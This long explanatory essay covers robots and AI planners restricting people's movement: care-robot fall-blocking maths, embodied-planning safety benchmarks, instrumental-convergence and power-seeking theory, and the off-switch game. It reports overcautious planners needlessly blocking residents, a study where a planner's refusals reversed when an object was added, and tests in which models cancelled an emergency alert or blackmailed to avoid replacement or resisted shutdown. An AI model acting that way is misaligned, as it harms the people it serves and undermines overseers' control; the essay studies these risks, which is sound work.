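On 9 May 2026, two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson in San Francisco, smashed its windows and climbed on it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, which relies on a single newspaper article, the car stayed put after one of the men grabbed its bumper, and remote staff declined Watson's request to move it. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had feared the men would kill him.

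Waymo called the January attack a "rare occurrence", which may well be true given its 15 million trips in 2025, but anyone can learn that standing in front of the car will hold it there. The easiest thing to change may be the instructions to remote staff. Waymo could have allowed the staff who were already talking to Fulop to back the car away slowly if its cameras showed a clear road behind it. This would rely on staff judging the scene correctly from video rather than on the software recognising an attacker.

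### Ten needless blocks a week

Even fairly accurate predictions can lead to mostly wrong decisions when the predicted event is rare. Suppose an unsteady resident tries to stand up 200 times a week, and one of those attempts would end in a fall. Her robot keeps her in her chair whenever it predicts a fall. It correctly flags 95% of the attempts that would end in a fall and wrongly flags 5% of those that wouldn't.

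The robot therefore makes 0.95 justified blocks a week on average. It also makes 5% of 199, or 9.95, needless ones. That is about one justified block and ten needless ones, so 91% of its blocks are wrong. In general, if b is the share of attempts that would end in a fall, h is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of safe attempts that it wrongly flags, then:

Share of blocks that are wrong = (1 − b) × f / [(1 − b) × f + b × h]

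A better detector helps, but it has to be much better:

| Detector right, in both directions | Justified blocks per week | Needless blocks per week | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 9.95 | 91% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.99 | 67% |
| 99.5% | 0.995 | 0.995 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.199 | 17% |

One fall a week is a lot. If a resident would fall only once every ten weeks, or once in 2,000 attempts, 99% of the blocks are wrong with the 95% detector and two in three are wrong even with the 99.9% detector. The steadier the resident, the larger the share of blocks that are wrong. A drunk-driving detector in every car would mostly stop sober people for the same reason.

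The designers could make the robot wait for stronger evidence. If it then wrongly flagged only 0.5% of safe attempts but missed 30% of falls, it would make about one needless block a week instead of ten. Which setting is better depends on how bad a needless block is.

A planner that assigns a penalty of 100 to a fall and 1 to a block would make the ten needless blocks. When the 95% detector flags an attempt, the chance of a fall is 0.95 out of 10.9, or about 9%. Letting her stand then has an expected penalty of almost 9, while blocking her has a penalty of 1, assuming that the block prevents the fall. The planner would block her every time, even with an accurate estimate that she probably wouldn't fall. To change its behaviour, the designers would have to raise the penalty for a block to about 9 or more, or give the robot something gentler to do. If it offered her an arm whenever the detector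 flagged an attempt, there would be ten unnecessary offers a week, which is annoying but doesn't keep her in a chair.

Blocking also hides the robot's mistakes. If the resident sits back down, nobody finds out whether she would have fallen. After four weeks, the care home has a record of about 44 blocks and probably no falls, which looks like a success. To learn how often the robot was wrong, the staff would need a trial in which the robot predicted falls but let her stand up, with a carer beside her.

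The 5% error rate may also be an average across many people. If one resident always rocks forward twice before getting up, and the detector classifies rocking as a loss of balance, it could flag nearly all of her 200 attempts while still being right 95% of the time across the care home.

### Language models as planners

A language-model planner might avoid some of these errors, for example by considering a resident's remark that she is only going next door. Most tests of these planners check whether they would harm someone, and only a few check whether they refuse too much.

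In an early study, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) gave ordinary-language instructions for robots to several models that were highly rated at the time. All the models failed the researchers' tests, and the harmful instructions that models accepted included taking away people's mobility aids. A robot could take away a walking frame even if it judged the person's balance correctly, because it treated the frame as just another object to put away.

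The models also labelled "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "able-bodied" people. A care robot with a prejudice like that could mispredict the behaviour of a resident who can't speak, for example if its planner gave less weight to their gestures. The study is out of date as a measure of current models, but its tests are still useful because few others include a task that restricts someone's movement.

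Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, built a much larger test called DESPITE, with 12,279 tasks. Each task gives the model a goal, a description of the scene and a list of possible actions, without marking which ones are dangerous. In one example, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal, but only putting it in a drawer is safe. A program checks each step of the plan against danger rules written in advance, so the verdict doesn't depend on another language model.

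The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous on about 28%. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, did best on safety. Of its workable plans, 81.4% were also safe, compared with 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

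To find out why larger models looked safer, Zhang and colleagues separated two abilities. Feasibility, F, is the share of tasks on which the model's plan achieves the goal. Safety intention, SI, is the share on which the model avoids danger, whether or not its plan would work. The share of tasks that it completes safely, S, is very close to the product of the two:

S ≈ F × SI

Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) had an F of 0.5% and an SI of 41.4%, so the formula gives an S of about 0.2%. Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) had an F of 52.5% and an SI of 52.0%, which gives an S of about 27%. The larger model completes far more tasks safely, mainly because more of its plans work. Across 18 open-source models, F ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while SI ranged only from about 38% to 57%.

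Three proprietary reasoning models, including GPT-5, reached an SI of 71% to 81%, so safety awareness can improve. Neither proprietary training nor reasoning seems to be enough by itself, since models with only one of them stayed below 57%. The companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to know what made the difference.

In the same study, models overlooked dangers more often when the safe plan needed extra steps, and a plan to walk with a resident has more steps than a plan to park in her doorway. Models also had particular trouble with "normative" dangers, such as breaches of privacy or social norms. In a smaller panel of seven models, tasks involving these dangers made up 15.7% of those on which every model avoided danger, but 42.5% of those on which every model failed. Blocking an adult's way without a good reason is more like a breach of a social norm than like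 a burn or a cut, so these planners may be prone to it.

A planner can also break the explicit safety rules it is given, or apply them too strictly. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested for both failures, using rules for a humanoid robot adapted from a standard for industrial robots. The robot had to slow to 30% of its top speed if a person was within a metre and stop if they were within half a metre. It also had to stop if its camera disconnected, sit down if its battery fell below 15%, and stay inside its workspace.

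The researchers used four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Qwen3 8B. In each session, a model had to handle 100 commands in a row, with made-up sensor readings and some attempts to talk it out of the rules. Each model had five sessions with the full conversation history and five with a shortened one, for a total of 40.

Claude and Gemini committed no violations or almost none, while GPT-4o-mini committed up to 13 in a session. Keeping only the last 20 messages and a summary reduced behavioural problems overall by 42% to 57% for the three cloud models, but GPT-4o-mini's outright violations rose from an average of 3.8 to 7.2 per session. A change that makes a planner more reliable overall can therefore make it more likely to break the most important rules.

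The study also counted overcompliance, such as refusing to move at all when the rules allow slow movement, or continuing to refuse after the person has stepped back. These refusals waste time in a factory, and they restrict the movement of anyone who depends on a robot to get out of a chair. Only Gemini consistently slowed down to the permitted speed instead of refusing.

A robot that follows its rules perfectly could cause the same trouble in a care home. A resident who needs to hold the robot's arm has to be within half a metre of it, so the rule would make the robot stop whenever she took hold. If she tried to squeeze past it in a narrow corridor, it would stop and stay in her way. The planner would be applying its rules correctly, but the people who chose them would have had a different building in mind.

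A planner may also refuse a harmful instruction once and accept it later. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) retested 846 unsafe tasks that Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model for planning robot actions, had refused. They kept the wording the same but added one everyday object to the picture of the scene. For 20.2% of the tasks, at least one of the objects they tried made the model comply. A randomly chosen object did this about as often as one picked for the task, so ordinary tidying might have the same effect. Asking again with an unchanged picture reversed a refusal only 0.24% of the time.

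### From a test to a home

None of these studies put a language-model planner in charge of a robot in a frail person's home, so their results could make a real robot look better or worse than it is. If a text description states that a child is near the table, the model doesn't have to notice the child. But when a model agrees in text to take away a walking frame, a real robot might still fail to do it, because a separate safety filter might stop the robot or its gripper might not be able to lift the frame.

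Tests that use pictures measure perception a little better. *SafeMind* (2025) contains 5,558 samples and separates errors in understanding the instruction from errors in perceiving the surroundings, planning the steps and carrying them out. In 750 pairs, the instruction stays the same but the picture changes. For example, "Turn on the microwave" is safe if the microwave is empty but dangerous if there is a cat in it. Leading models, including GPT-4o, still made dangerous mistakes. But an image generator made the pictures, while a real robot may have to rely on a camera at knee height in a dim hallway, perhaps with a coat hanging in front of it.

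These paired pictures also help measure needless restrictions, because a model that refused everything would avoid every hazard but fail on the safe half of each pair. However, half the pictures show a hazard, whereas only one in 200 of the resident's attempts to stand would end in a fall. A planner that wrongly refused 5% of the safe tasks would score quite well on the test and still needlessly block the resident ten times a week. Estimating how often a planner would do this requires testing it over many ordinary days in which nothing bad was going to happen.

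A test can also miss a restriction because nobody defined it as a harm. DESPITE counts a plan as safe if it triggers none of the dangers encoded for that task. Suppose the task is to bring a resident her pills without letting her fall, and the planner wheels her walking frame into the next room before handing over the pills. The plan would pass unless someone had encoded taking away the frame as a danger. Training a planner to score well on such tasks could even make it more restrictive, since a person who can't get up is less likely to fall.

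The people in these tests also don't do much. In the humanoid study, the operator's approach followed a fixed script, and the "human" robot in Winfield's arena always turned away from an obstacle. A real resident may discover that the robot stops when she stands close and use that to get it out of the kitchen. In Bajrami and colleagues' early simulations, the models ranked in the same order as in the text tests, which is some evidence that the results carry over. But *SafeMind* reports that objects in two popular simulators can float in mid-air. Bajrami and colleagues are still running tests on a physical humanoid, and even a good result would cover sessions of only 100 commands, which a resident might give in a few days.

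## When restricting people helps a machine reach its goal

A robot can keep a resident indoors without misjudging anything. If its objective is to prevent falls, and she falls less often behind a locked door, then locking her in helps it meet that objective.

The argument that machines could restrict people in this way has four premises:

1. The machine has a planner that picks actions by how well their predicted results meet an objective.
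2. People's movements affect how well the machine meets that objective.
3. The objective gives people's freedom to move too little weight, or none.
4. The machine has some way of restricting people, and its software can predict what this would achieve.

If all four are true, restricting someone can score better than doing nothing. The planner still might not do it, because another action could score even better. *Instrumental convergence*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates this with a trip to San Francisco. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you there, but so would a $400 one. Similarly, a robot that has to prevent falls may score better by offering the resident an arm than by restricting their movement.

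Designers can unintentionally give freedom too little weight by writing an objective that leaves it out. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions a simulated agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that visibly needed water. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Similarly, a robot whose objective counts only falls gets an excellent score if a resident never gets up.

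This overlaps with faulty reasoning, since setting a weight too low is one of the errors described earlier. But a robot that blocks a doorway because it mistook an umbrella for a walking stick will move once its software identifies the umbrella. If the robot blocks the doorway because doing so helps it reach its programmed goal, better perception won't make it move, and anything that keeps the restriction in place also helps it reach that goal.

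### What a locked day has to cost

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the makers of a robot rate a fall at 100. The resident's risk of falling is 1% a day if her front door is open and 0.1% if the robot locks it. Let c be the charge that the makers put on each day she spends locked in. Over 30 days, the expected costs are:

Door open: 30 × 0.01 × 100 = 30

Door locked: 30 × 0.001 × 100 + 30c = 3 + 30c

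If the makers never thought about locked doors, c is 0. The planner then compares 30 with 3 and locks the door. It does the same for any c below 0.9, because locking the door saves 27 over 30 days, or 0.9 a day.

It's easier to judge whether a penalty of 0.9 is fair by converting it to days. The lock prevents one fall about every 111 days, so a penalty of 0.9 makes 111 days of confinement count as much as one fall. Many people would probably find the confinement much worse, though a woman whose last fall broke her hip might not.

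If a gentler option, a spoken warning at the door, cuts the daily risk of a fall to 0.6%, the expected penalty for falls over 30 days is 18. Locking the door would then reduce that penalty by only another 15, or 0.5 a day, so a daily penalty above 0.5 for locking it is enough to keep the door open.

| Option | Expected cost of falls over 30 days | Total if c = 0.4 | Total if c = 0.7 | Total if c = 1 |
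|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Leave it open and warn her | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Lock the door | 3 | 15 | 24 | 33 |

With a penalty of 0.7 for restricting the resident, the robot locks her in only if it can't give the warning. So its makers could keep her free by adding the warning as an option, without changing how much weight the robot's objective gives her freedom.

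Now suppose that c is 0, the robot can't give the warning, and the resident has a phone. If she calls her daughter on the first morning, there is an even chance that the daughter gets the door unlocked for the whole month. The expected cost is then 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 30 = 16.5, compared with 3 if the robot keeps her from the phone. Keeping her from the phone therefore lowers the planner's expected cost by 13.5, even though its objective includes nothing about phones.

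This incentive is stronger the further ahead the planner looks. Stopping the call saves 0.45 for each remaining day, so it is worth 13.5 at the start of the month and 4.5 with ten days left. A planner that considers only the current day would gain just 0.45. The incentive also depends on the charge for confinement. With a charge of c per locked day, stopping the call is worth 13.5 − 15c, which reaches zero when c is 0.9. The planner stops gaining from the lock at the same charge, so the makers can remove the incentive to hide the confinement by charging at least 0.9 per day for the confinement itself.

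The robot would also need a way to keep her from the phone, such as an arm that can put it on a high shelf, and software that can predict what would happen if she called her daughter. A robot with only a map, a lock and a table of risks has neither.

A car could have the same kind of incentive. Suppose its planner earns 10 points for a completed trip and nothing for one that ends early, and a passenger asks to get out halfway. The planner will drive on unless the penalty for ignoring him is more than 10 points. If he can call remote staff who would stop the car half the time, blocking the call raises the planner's expected score by 5 points. The makers could fix this by counting the trip as complete wherever the passenger asks to get out. Stopping would then earn as much as driving on, and even a small penalty for ignoring him would make the planner stop. Waymo's cars let riders end a trip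 early, so there is no sign that their software works this way.

### From falls to almost any goal

The locked door is a direct case, because the objective is about falls and confinement prevents them. The phone call is an example of a more general problem. People can interrupt almost anything a machine does by calling for help, changing a setting or switching it off. A robot that washes dishes doesn't normally gain anything by restricting people. But if someone is walking towards its off switch, the robot would finish more dishes if they didn't reach it.

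In a 2008 paper, Steve Omohundro described what he called "basic AI drives". *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) summarises his claim that most highly capable AI systems would have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and gather resources, whatever those goals were. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals, because these improve the chances of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

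A robot might try to avoid being switched off even if it has no survival instinct. Arbital compares this to air travel, where nearly everyone on a plane has bought a ticket because they want to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". If someone switches off a coffee-fetching robot on its way to the kitchen, there will be no coffee, so a robot that can foresee this has a reason to prevent it. It could stand between the person and the switch, or it could fetch the coffee before they get there, which restricts nobody.

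Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved part of the claim in a mathematical model. The model divides the world into regions, and an agent can act in each one. Some actions yield resources that the agent can use in other regions. The agent always follows the plan with the highest total score, which is the sum of its scores for the final state of each region.

Suppose that people live in one of these regions and that nothing that happens there affects the agent's score. Suppose also that the agent can take resources from the region at no lasting cost, and that these would let it score higher elsewhere than it could without them. Then every best plan involves taking resources from the people's region. If the agent does care about the region, it still takes them whenever

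G > Δu

Here G is the extra score that the resources make possible elsewhere, and Δu is the largest effect that any change in the region could have on the agent's score. The locked door has much the same structure, with 27 points for prevented falls on one side and 30c on the other, but the robot benefits from fewer falls rather than from resources.

A toy world in the same paper shows that caring about a region may not be enough to protect it. Each region is a row of squares marked 0, 1 or burnt. The agent gains one unit of energy by burning a square and uses one to turn a 0 into a 1. It earns points for every 1, and the points vary by region. If the people's region earns nothing, the agent usually burns nearly all of it for energy. If the region does earn points, the agent turns as many squares as it can into 1s and burns the rest. Either way, it doesn't leave the region as the people there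 might have wanted. A care robot that earned points for keeping its resident warm and well fed would give weight to her interests, but it might earn the most by keeping her at home, where it controls the heating and the meals.

These theorems describe an agent that can find the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems may reveal little about the plans a program with limited computing power would find.

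### How many objectives favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how common such incentives are across all possible objectives. They define a state's power as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions, which assign a reward to each state:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. E is the average over the possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

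An agent with more options has more power in this sense. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state it can be in. An agent that can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of the two states' rewards.

The theorems about what such agents tend to do depend on four assumptions:

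- The world has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and what happens next depends only on that state and its action. Mathematicians call this a fully observable finite Markov decision process.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that it always takes the best action for its reward function.
- The possible futures have a certain symmetry. One choice must lead to a set of futures that contains a copy of the futures the other choice leads to.
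- "Most" reward functions means most of the ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states.

For example, suppose a robot can end up permanently off, in the kitchen or in the hall, and the rewards for these three states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six possible orders. Off gets the highest reward in two of them, so in the other four the robot does better by staying on. With ten final states, one of which is off, staying on is better in nine-tenths of the possible orders.

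These theorems are about an agent keeping its own options open. Turner and colleagues mention a physically restrained person as an example of someone with little power, but they don't prove that agents will tend to restrain people. They only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at others' expense, and they say it isn't yet formally understood when power-seeking takes power from others.

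*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, later removed the requirement that the agent be optimal. Its result requires only that designers can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes by changing something like its reward function. This covers many more kinds of decision-making, including any based on expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes. But the result still depends on counting the ways rewards can be rearranged, which is not how designers choose objectives.

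### Machines with few options

Many machines can't do what the argument requires. The Assist robot described earlier can only talk and gesture, and a hoist has no planner. A robotaxi's planner chooses paths and speeds, but presumably can't cut off a passenger's phone call.

This reply works well for the phone example but less well for the locked door. Any robot with wheels can stand in a doorway, and one connected to a smart home may control the lock. A language-model planner may also combine simple movements into an action that nobody listed, such as putting a walking frame in a cupboard. As robots become able to do more household tasks, they will also have more ways to restrict people.

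According to Arbital's article, machine-learning systems in 2016 didn't seem advanced enough for the general pattern to appear. That assessment is now ten years old. Even a simple system could produce the locked-door case, since it would need only a lock and a short table of risks.

### Systems that may not maximise anything

The argument assumes that the machine picks whatever scores best, but a trained system might not score its options. Turner now stresses this on his website, TurnTrout, where he writes that his first paper on power-seeking strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained system tries to maximise. Reward shapes a system's behaviour during training, but the finished system may not calculate or pursue it. He considers the focus on optimal policies misleading for AI safety, though he still values the theorems and thinks the later paper has a chance of applying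 to realistic systems.

The objection doesn't apply to a machine whose engineers wrote an explicit planner, because the planner scores and compares the machine's options. It is more serious for systems that learn all their behaviour, but these could still learn to restrict people as a habit. If a car is rewarded during training for completing trips, and it happens to complete more of them when it responds slowly to stop requests, training will make slow responses more likely. This can happen even if the car's software has no representation of the passenger's wishes.

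Punishing such behaviour during training might not remove it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that power-seeking often produces results that people reward, so training against it could teach a system to do it discreetly or where nobody is checking. But a habit is less flexible than a plan, so a car that had learned to respond slowly probably wouldn't interfere with a phone call unless something similar had been rewarded in training.

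Language models seem to understand limits that nobody states, which is another reason to doubt that a machine would restrict people to reach its goal. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused, saying this would cause unnecessary harm. A language-model planner might likewise understand that "prevent falls" doesn't mean "lock her in".

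That seems plausible for outrageous plans. But a model's answers in a conversation are weak evidence of what it will do when it controls a robot, and the planners that Zhang and colleagues tested had particular trouble with breaches of privacy and social norms. Keeping an unsteady woman in at night is also much less outrageous than giving people cancer. Some relatives would call it good care, and a model trained on human writing could classify it the same way.

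### Forbidding the step

If the makers forbid the robot to lock the door but keep the same objective, the planner will choose the next best option, which may also restrict her. Suppose parking in the doorway would cut her daily risk to 0.2%. The expected penalty over 30 days is then 6, compared with 18 for a warning and 30 for doing nothing, so the robot parks in the doorway. If the makers forbid that too, it might hide her walking frame next.

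A rule about effects, such as "Never stop a person who is trying to leave", would cover all three, but the robot could misjudge whether someone is trying to leave. The rule would also need an exception for emergencies, and the robot could use that exception every evening unless it was as narrow as the one suggested earlier.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also discuss building machines that don't look for the best plan. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed agents that accept any plan that is good enough. If the fall-prevention robot accepts any plan with an expected cost below 20, both the warning, at 18, and the lock, at 3, are acceptable. The robot's choice might depend on which plan the software considers first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this approach would be safe by itself. Designers could also make the robot uncertain about what the resident wants, so that her objections count as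 evidence.

The simplest protection may be a mechanical handle on the inside of the front door that the robot's software can't disable. The robot then couldn't lock her in, however much that would reduce her falls. It could still stand in her way, so the makers would also need to penalize the robot for confining her by any means.

### How general the incentive is

Philosophers have mostly attacked the general claim. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's thesis confuses what is useful to have with what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he won't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

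Gathering resources would delay the milk, but locking the door takes a second and carries no penalty unless the robot's makers have added one. Gallow's point explains why most machines wouldn't use elaborate schemes, but it gives much less reassurance about restrictions that are quick and easy to impose.

Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. If it has two options with different expected results, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, he finds only a few biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's current desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

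The bias against chance is modest. In Gallow's illustration, the agent picks the option that leaves least to chance about 38% of the time, and the other two about 33% and 29%. The bias seems relevant to locked doors, because a robot can predict more confidently where a resident will be tonight if she can't go out. But an option that leaves less to chance is also more likely to be the agent's worst choice, because it could just as easily guarantee something the agent doesn't want.

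Random desires are a poor model of a care robot because its makers will deliberately give it an objective about people, quite possibly about their falls. The general statistics are therefore less relevant, and a direct incentive to restrict people is more likely than it would be with a random objective.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without relying on random desires. If a goal requires a machine to keep working for some time, shutting the machine down early means it achieves less of that goal. This follows from the goal itself, so the argument doesn't depend on how common such goals are. But the argument gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, and the paper accepts that this is "an incentive, not a prediction". In the phone example, the incentive ranged from 0.45 to 13.5, depending on how far ahead the planner looked. A penalty of 20 for taking away someone's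 phone would outweigh it in every case.

Thorstad mainly disputes the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Supporting that claim takes much more than showing that power is useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might have similar scruples.

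Thorstad also challenges the counting in Turner and colleagues' theorems. In their model, being off is a single state that the agent can never leave, which is why so few rearrangements favour it. He replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent also can't leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either designers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being off, in which case counting states doesn't predict behaviour very well.

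His last objection is that nobody's values are a random rearrangement. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Training a machine is also selective, though imperfectly so.

These are good objections to predicting a machine's behaviour from a count of possible objectives. They don't apply to the locked-door example, because that calculation uses only one known objective, preventing falls. If the makers include no penalty for confining people, the planner locks the door, even if it would leave the door open under nearly every other possible objective.

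There are also two narrower criticisms of the general claim. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its own goals. If they are right, there is less reason to expect a robot to stop a carer from changing its settings. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that the general argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. The fall-prevention robot's design includes a simple one, in which an action promotes the robot's goal if it lowers the expected cost.

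Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he says the claim may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Today's care robots and robotaxis are far from having that chance, so it is more useful to ask what their objectives include and what they can do to achieve them.

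### The trapped executive

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a simulated test in which language models could benefit from leaving someone trapped. Each model monitored a company's emergency alerts and could cancel any that didn't need a response. Lawfare reports that an executive was stuck in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and that the automatic call for help had to go through the model. VentureBeat reports that the cancel function was meant for drills, and that most of the models tested used it to let the executive die, which prevented their own replacement.

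Cancelling the alert restricts the man's movement because rescuers could have got him out of the room. If the model cancelled it to avoid being replaced, cancelling it was also an instrumental step. The test therefore comes closer than the locked door to the general claim that restricting a person can help a machine reach its goal when that person could interrupt it.

"Most" refers to the number of models that cancelled the alert, not how often each one did. The 96% figure that often appears in coverage of this research comes from a different test, in which models could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

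Anthropic called the server-room setup "extremely contrived". The researchers made the man's rescue conflict directly with the model's continued use and gave the model control of the only alert. A model might also have treated such a neat dilemma as fiction. The test showed that many models of the time would take the harmful option when a scenario offered it so directly, but it can't show how often such a situation would arise in a real building, where the man might have a phone or a colleague might hear him shouting. Companies have since released many newer models, so the result shouldn't be taken to describe current ones.

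Some language models have also resisted being shut down. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found this in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, and Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* demonstrated it with a robot dog in 2026. Google DeepMind researchers have offered a rival explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous, and a small replication on BlueDot supports it. Resisting shutdown doesn't by itself restrict anyone's movement, but it would if a robot kept a person away from its off switch.

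There is no well-known case of a deployed robot restricting someone because its planner calculated that doing so would help it reach a goal. The incidents described earlier have more ordinary explanations. The cars in Wuhan had probably lost their connection, and the Waymo that stayed put while a man attacked it was following a rule its designers had chosen.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no machine has restricted people to reach its goal. Incident reports usually describe what a machine did, but rarely list the options its planner compared or their scores. If a care robot locked a door because this saved 27 points in its planner's scoring, the care home's records might show only a locked door and a month without falls, and the staff could easily conclude that the robot was working well.

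## Whether a machine should defer to the person it serves

A machine defers to someone when it lets their decision stand even though its own estimate favours another action. A robot that locks the door to prevent falls has no reason to defer to a resident who objects, because its objective already fixes what counts as a good result. If its designers instead make it uncertain about what she wants, it can treat her objection as evidence of this, and letting her decide can score better than locking the door.

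### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. It aims to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U and can only assign probabilities to its possible values. The robot moves first and can do one of these things:

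- Act straight away and leave her no chance to object. This is worth E[U], the average of U over those probabilities.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Tell her what it plans and wait. She then lets it go ahead or presses the switch.

An informed human who makes no mistakes lets the robot act if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. This can't be lower than either alternative:

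E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative, waiting is strictly better because her decision gives it information about U. If she pressed the switch at random, her decision would give it no information, and the robot would have no reason to wait.

Suppose a robotaxi passenger says stop on a rainy night, but the car's software calculates that he has probably mistaken this street for his own. Driving on is worth +10 to him with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and stopping is worth 0. If the car always drives on, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A passenger who never errs would choose to drive on only when that is better for him, so deferring to him is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, and the car should let him decide.

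Now suppose that he makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is then worth:

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

With p = 0.6 this is 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 when e is above 0.4. With p = 0.9, driving on is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10e, so the limit is only 0.1. In general, a car that favours driving on overrides the passenger when

e > 1 − p

Since 1 − p is the chance that driving on is a mistake, the car overrides the person when it estimates that he is more likely to be wrong than it is. For example, a car that is 90% sure it should drive on will override someone it expects to be right four times out of five.

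This rule assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If the designers rate wrongly driving on at −50 instead of −10, the limit at p = 0.9 rises from 0.1 to about 0.36. How often people make mistakes also depends on the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who lets the action go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 5, she decides wrongly 12% of the time when U is 10 or −10, but 40% of the time when it is 2 or −2. A machine using this model would rate a passenger as more reliable when he asks to get out of a frightening situation than when he picks between two similar routes.

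Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine uncertain about everything, because a robot that constantly asks permission will annoy its owner. In the paper's simulations, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to defer but were less useful, especially when they had many actions to choose from.

### Whom the machine rates as error-prone

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. They add that this argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

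People with dementia fall between these cases. Suppose a care robot rates a resident with dementia at e = 0.3 and another resident at e = 0.05. It estimates a 75% chance that each would be better off staying in tonight, so the limit is 0.25. It overrides the resident with dementia and defers to the other, even though its evidence about the evening is the same for both. If better software raises the estimate to 96%, the limit falls to 0.04 and the robot overrides both. A more confident machine therefore defers less, even if the people it serves are no less reliable than before.

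How often the machine overrides the human depends on what its designers count as an error. In the game, U is what the action is worth to the human, so she errs only if she chooses against her own preferences. A walk to a neighbour's flat in the dark may be risky and still be what she most wants. If the software counts every choice that differs from its own as an error, its estimate of e rises each time, and it overrides her more often. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 guards against the same misjudgement by human carers. They must presume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show that she lacks it.

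Using a single error rate for each person also makes little sense, because error rates, like capacity, depend on the decision. A man who can't say what year it is may almost never be wrong about whether a strap hurts. A robot could start with a low error rate e for every decision and let only a human assessor raise it, for one kind of decision at a time.

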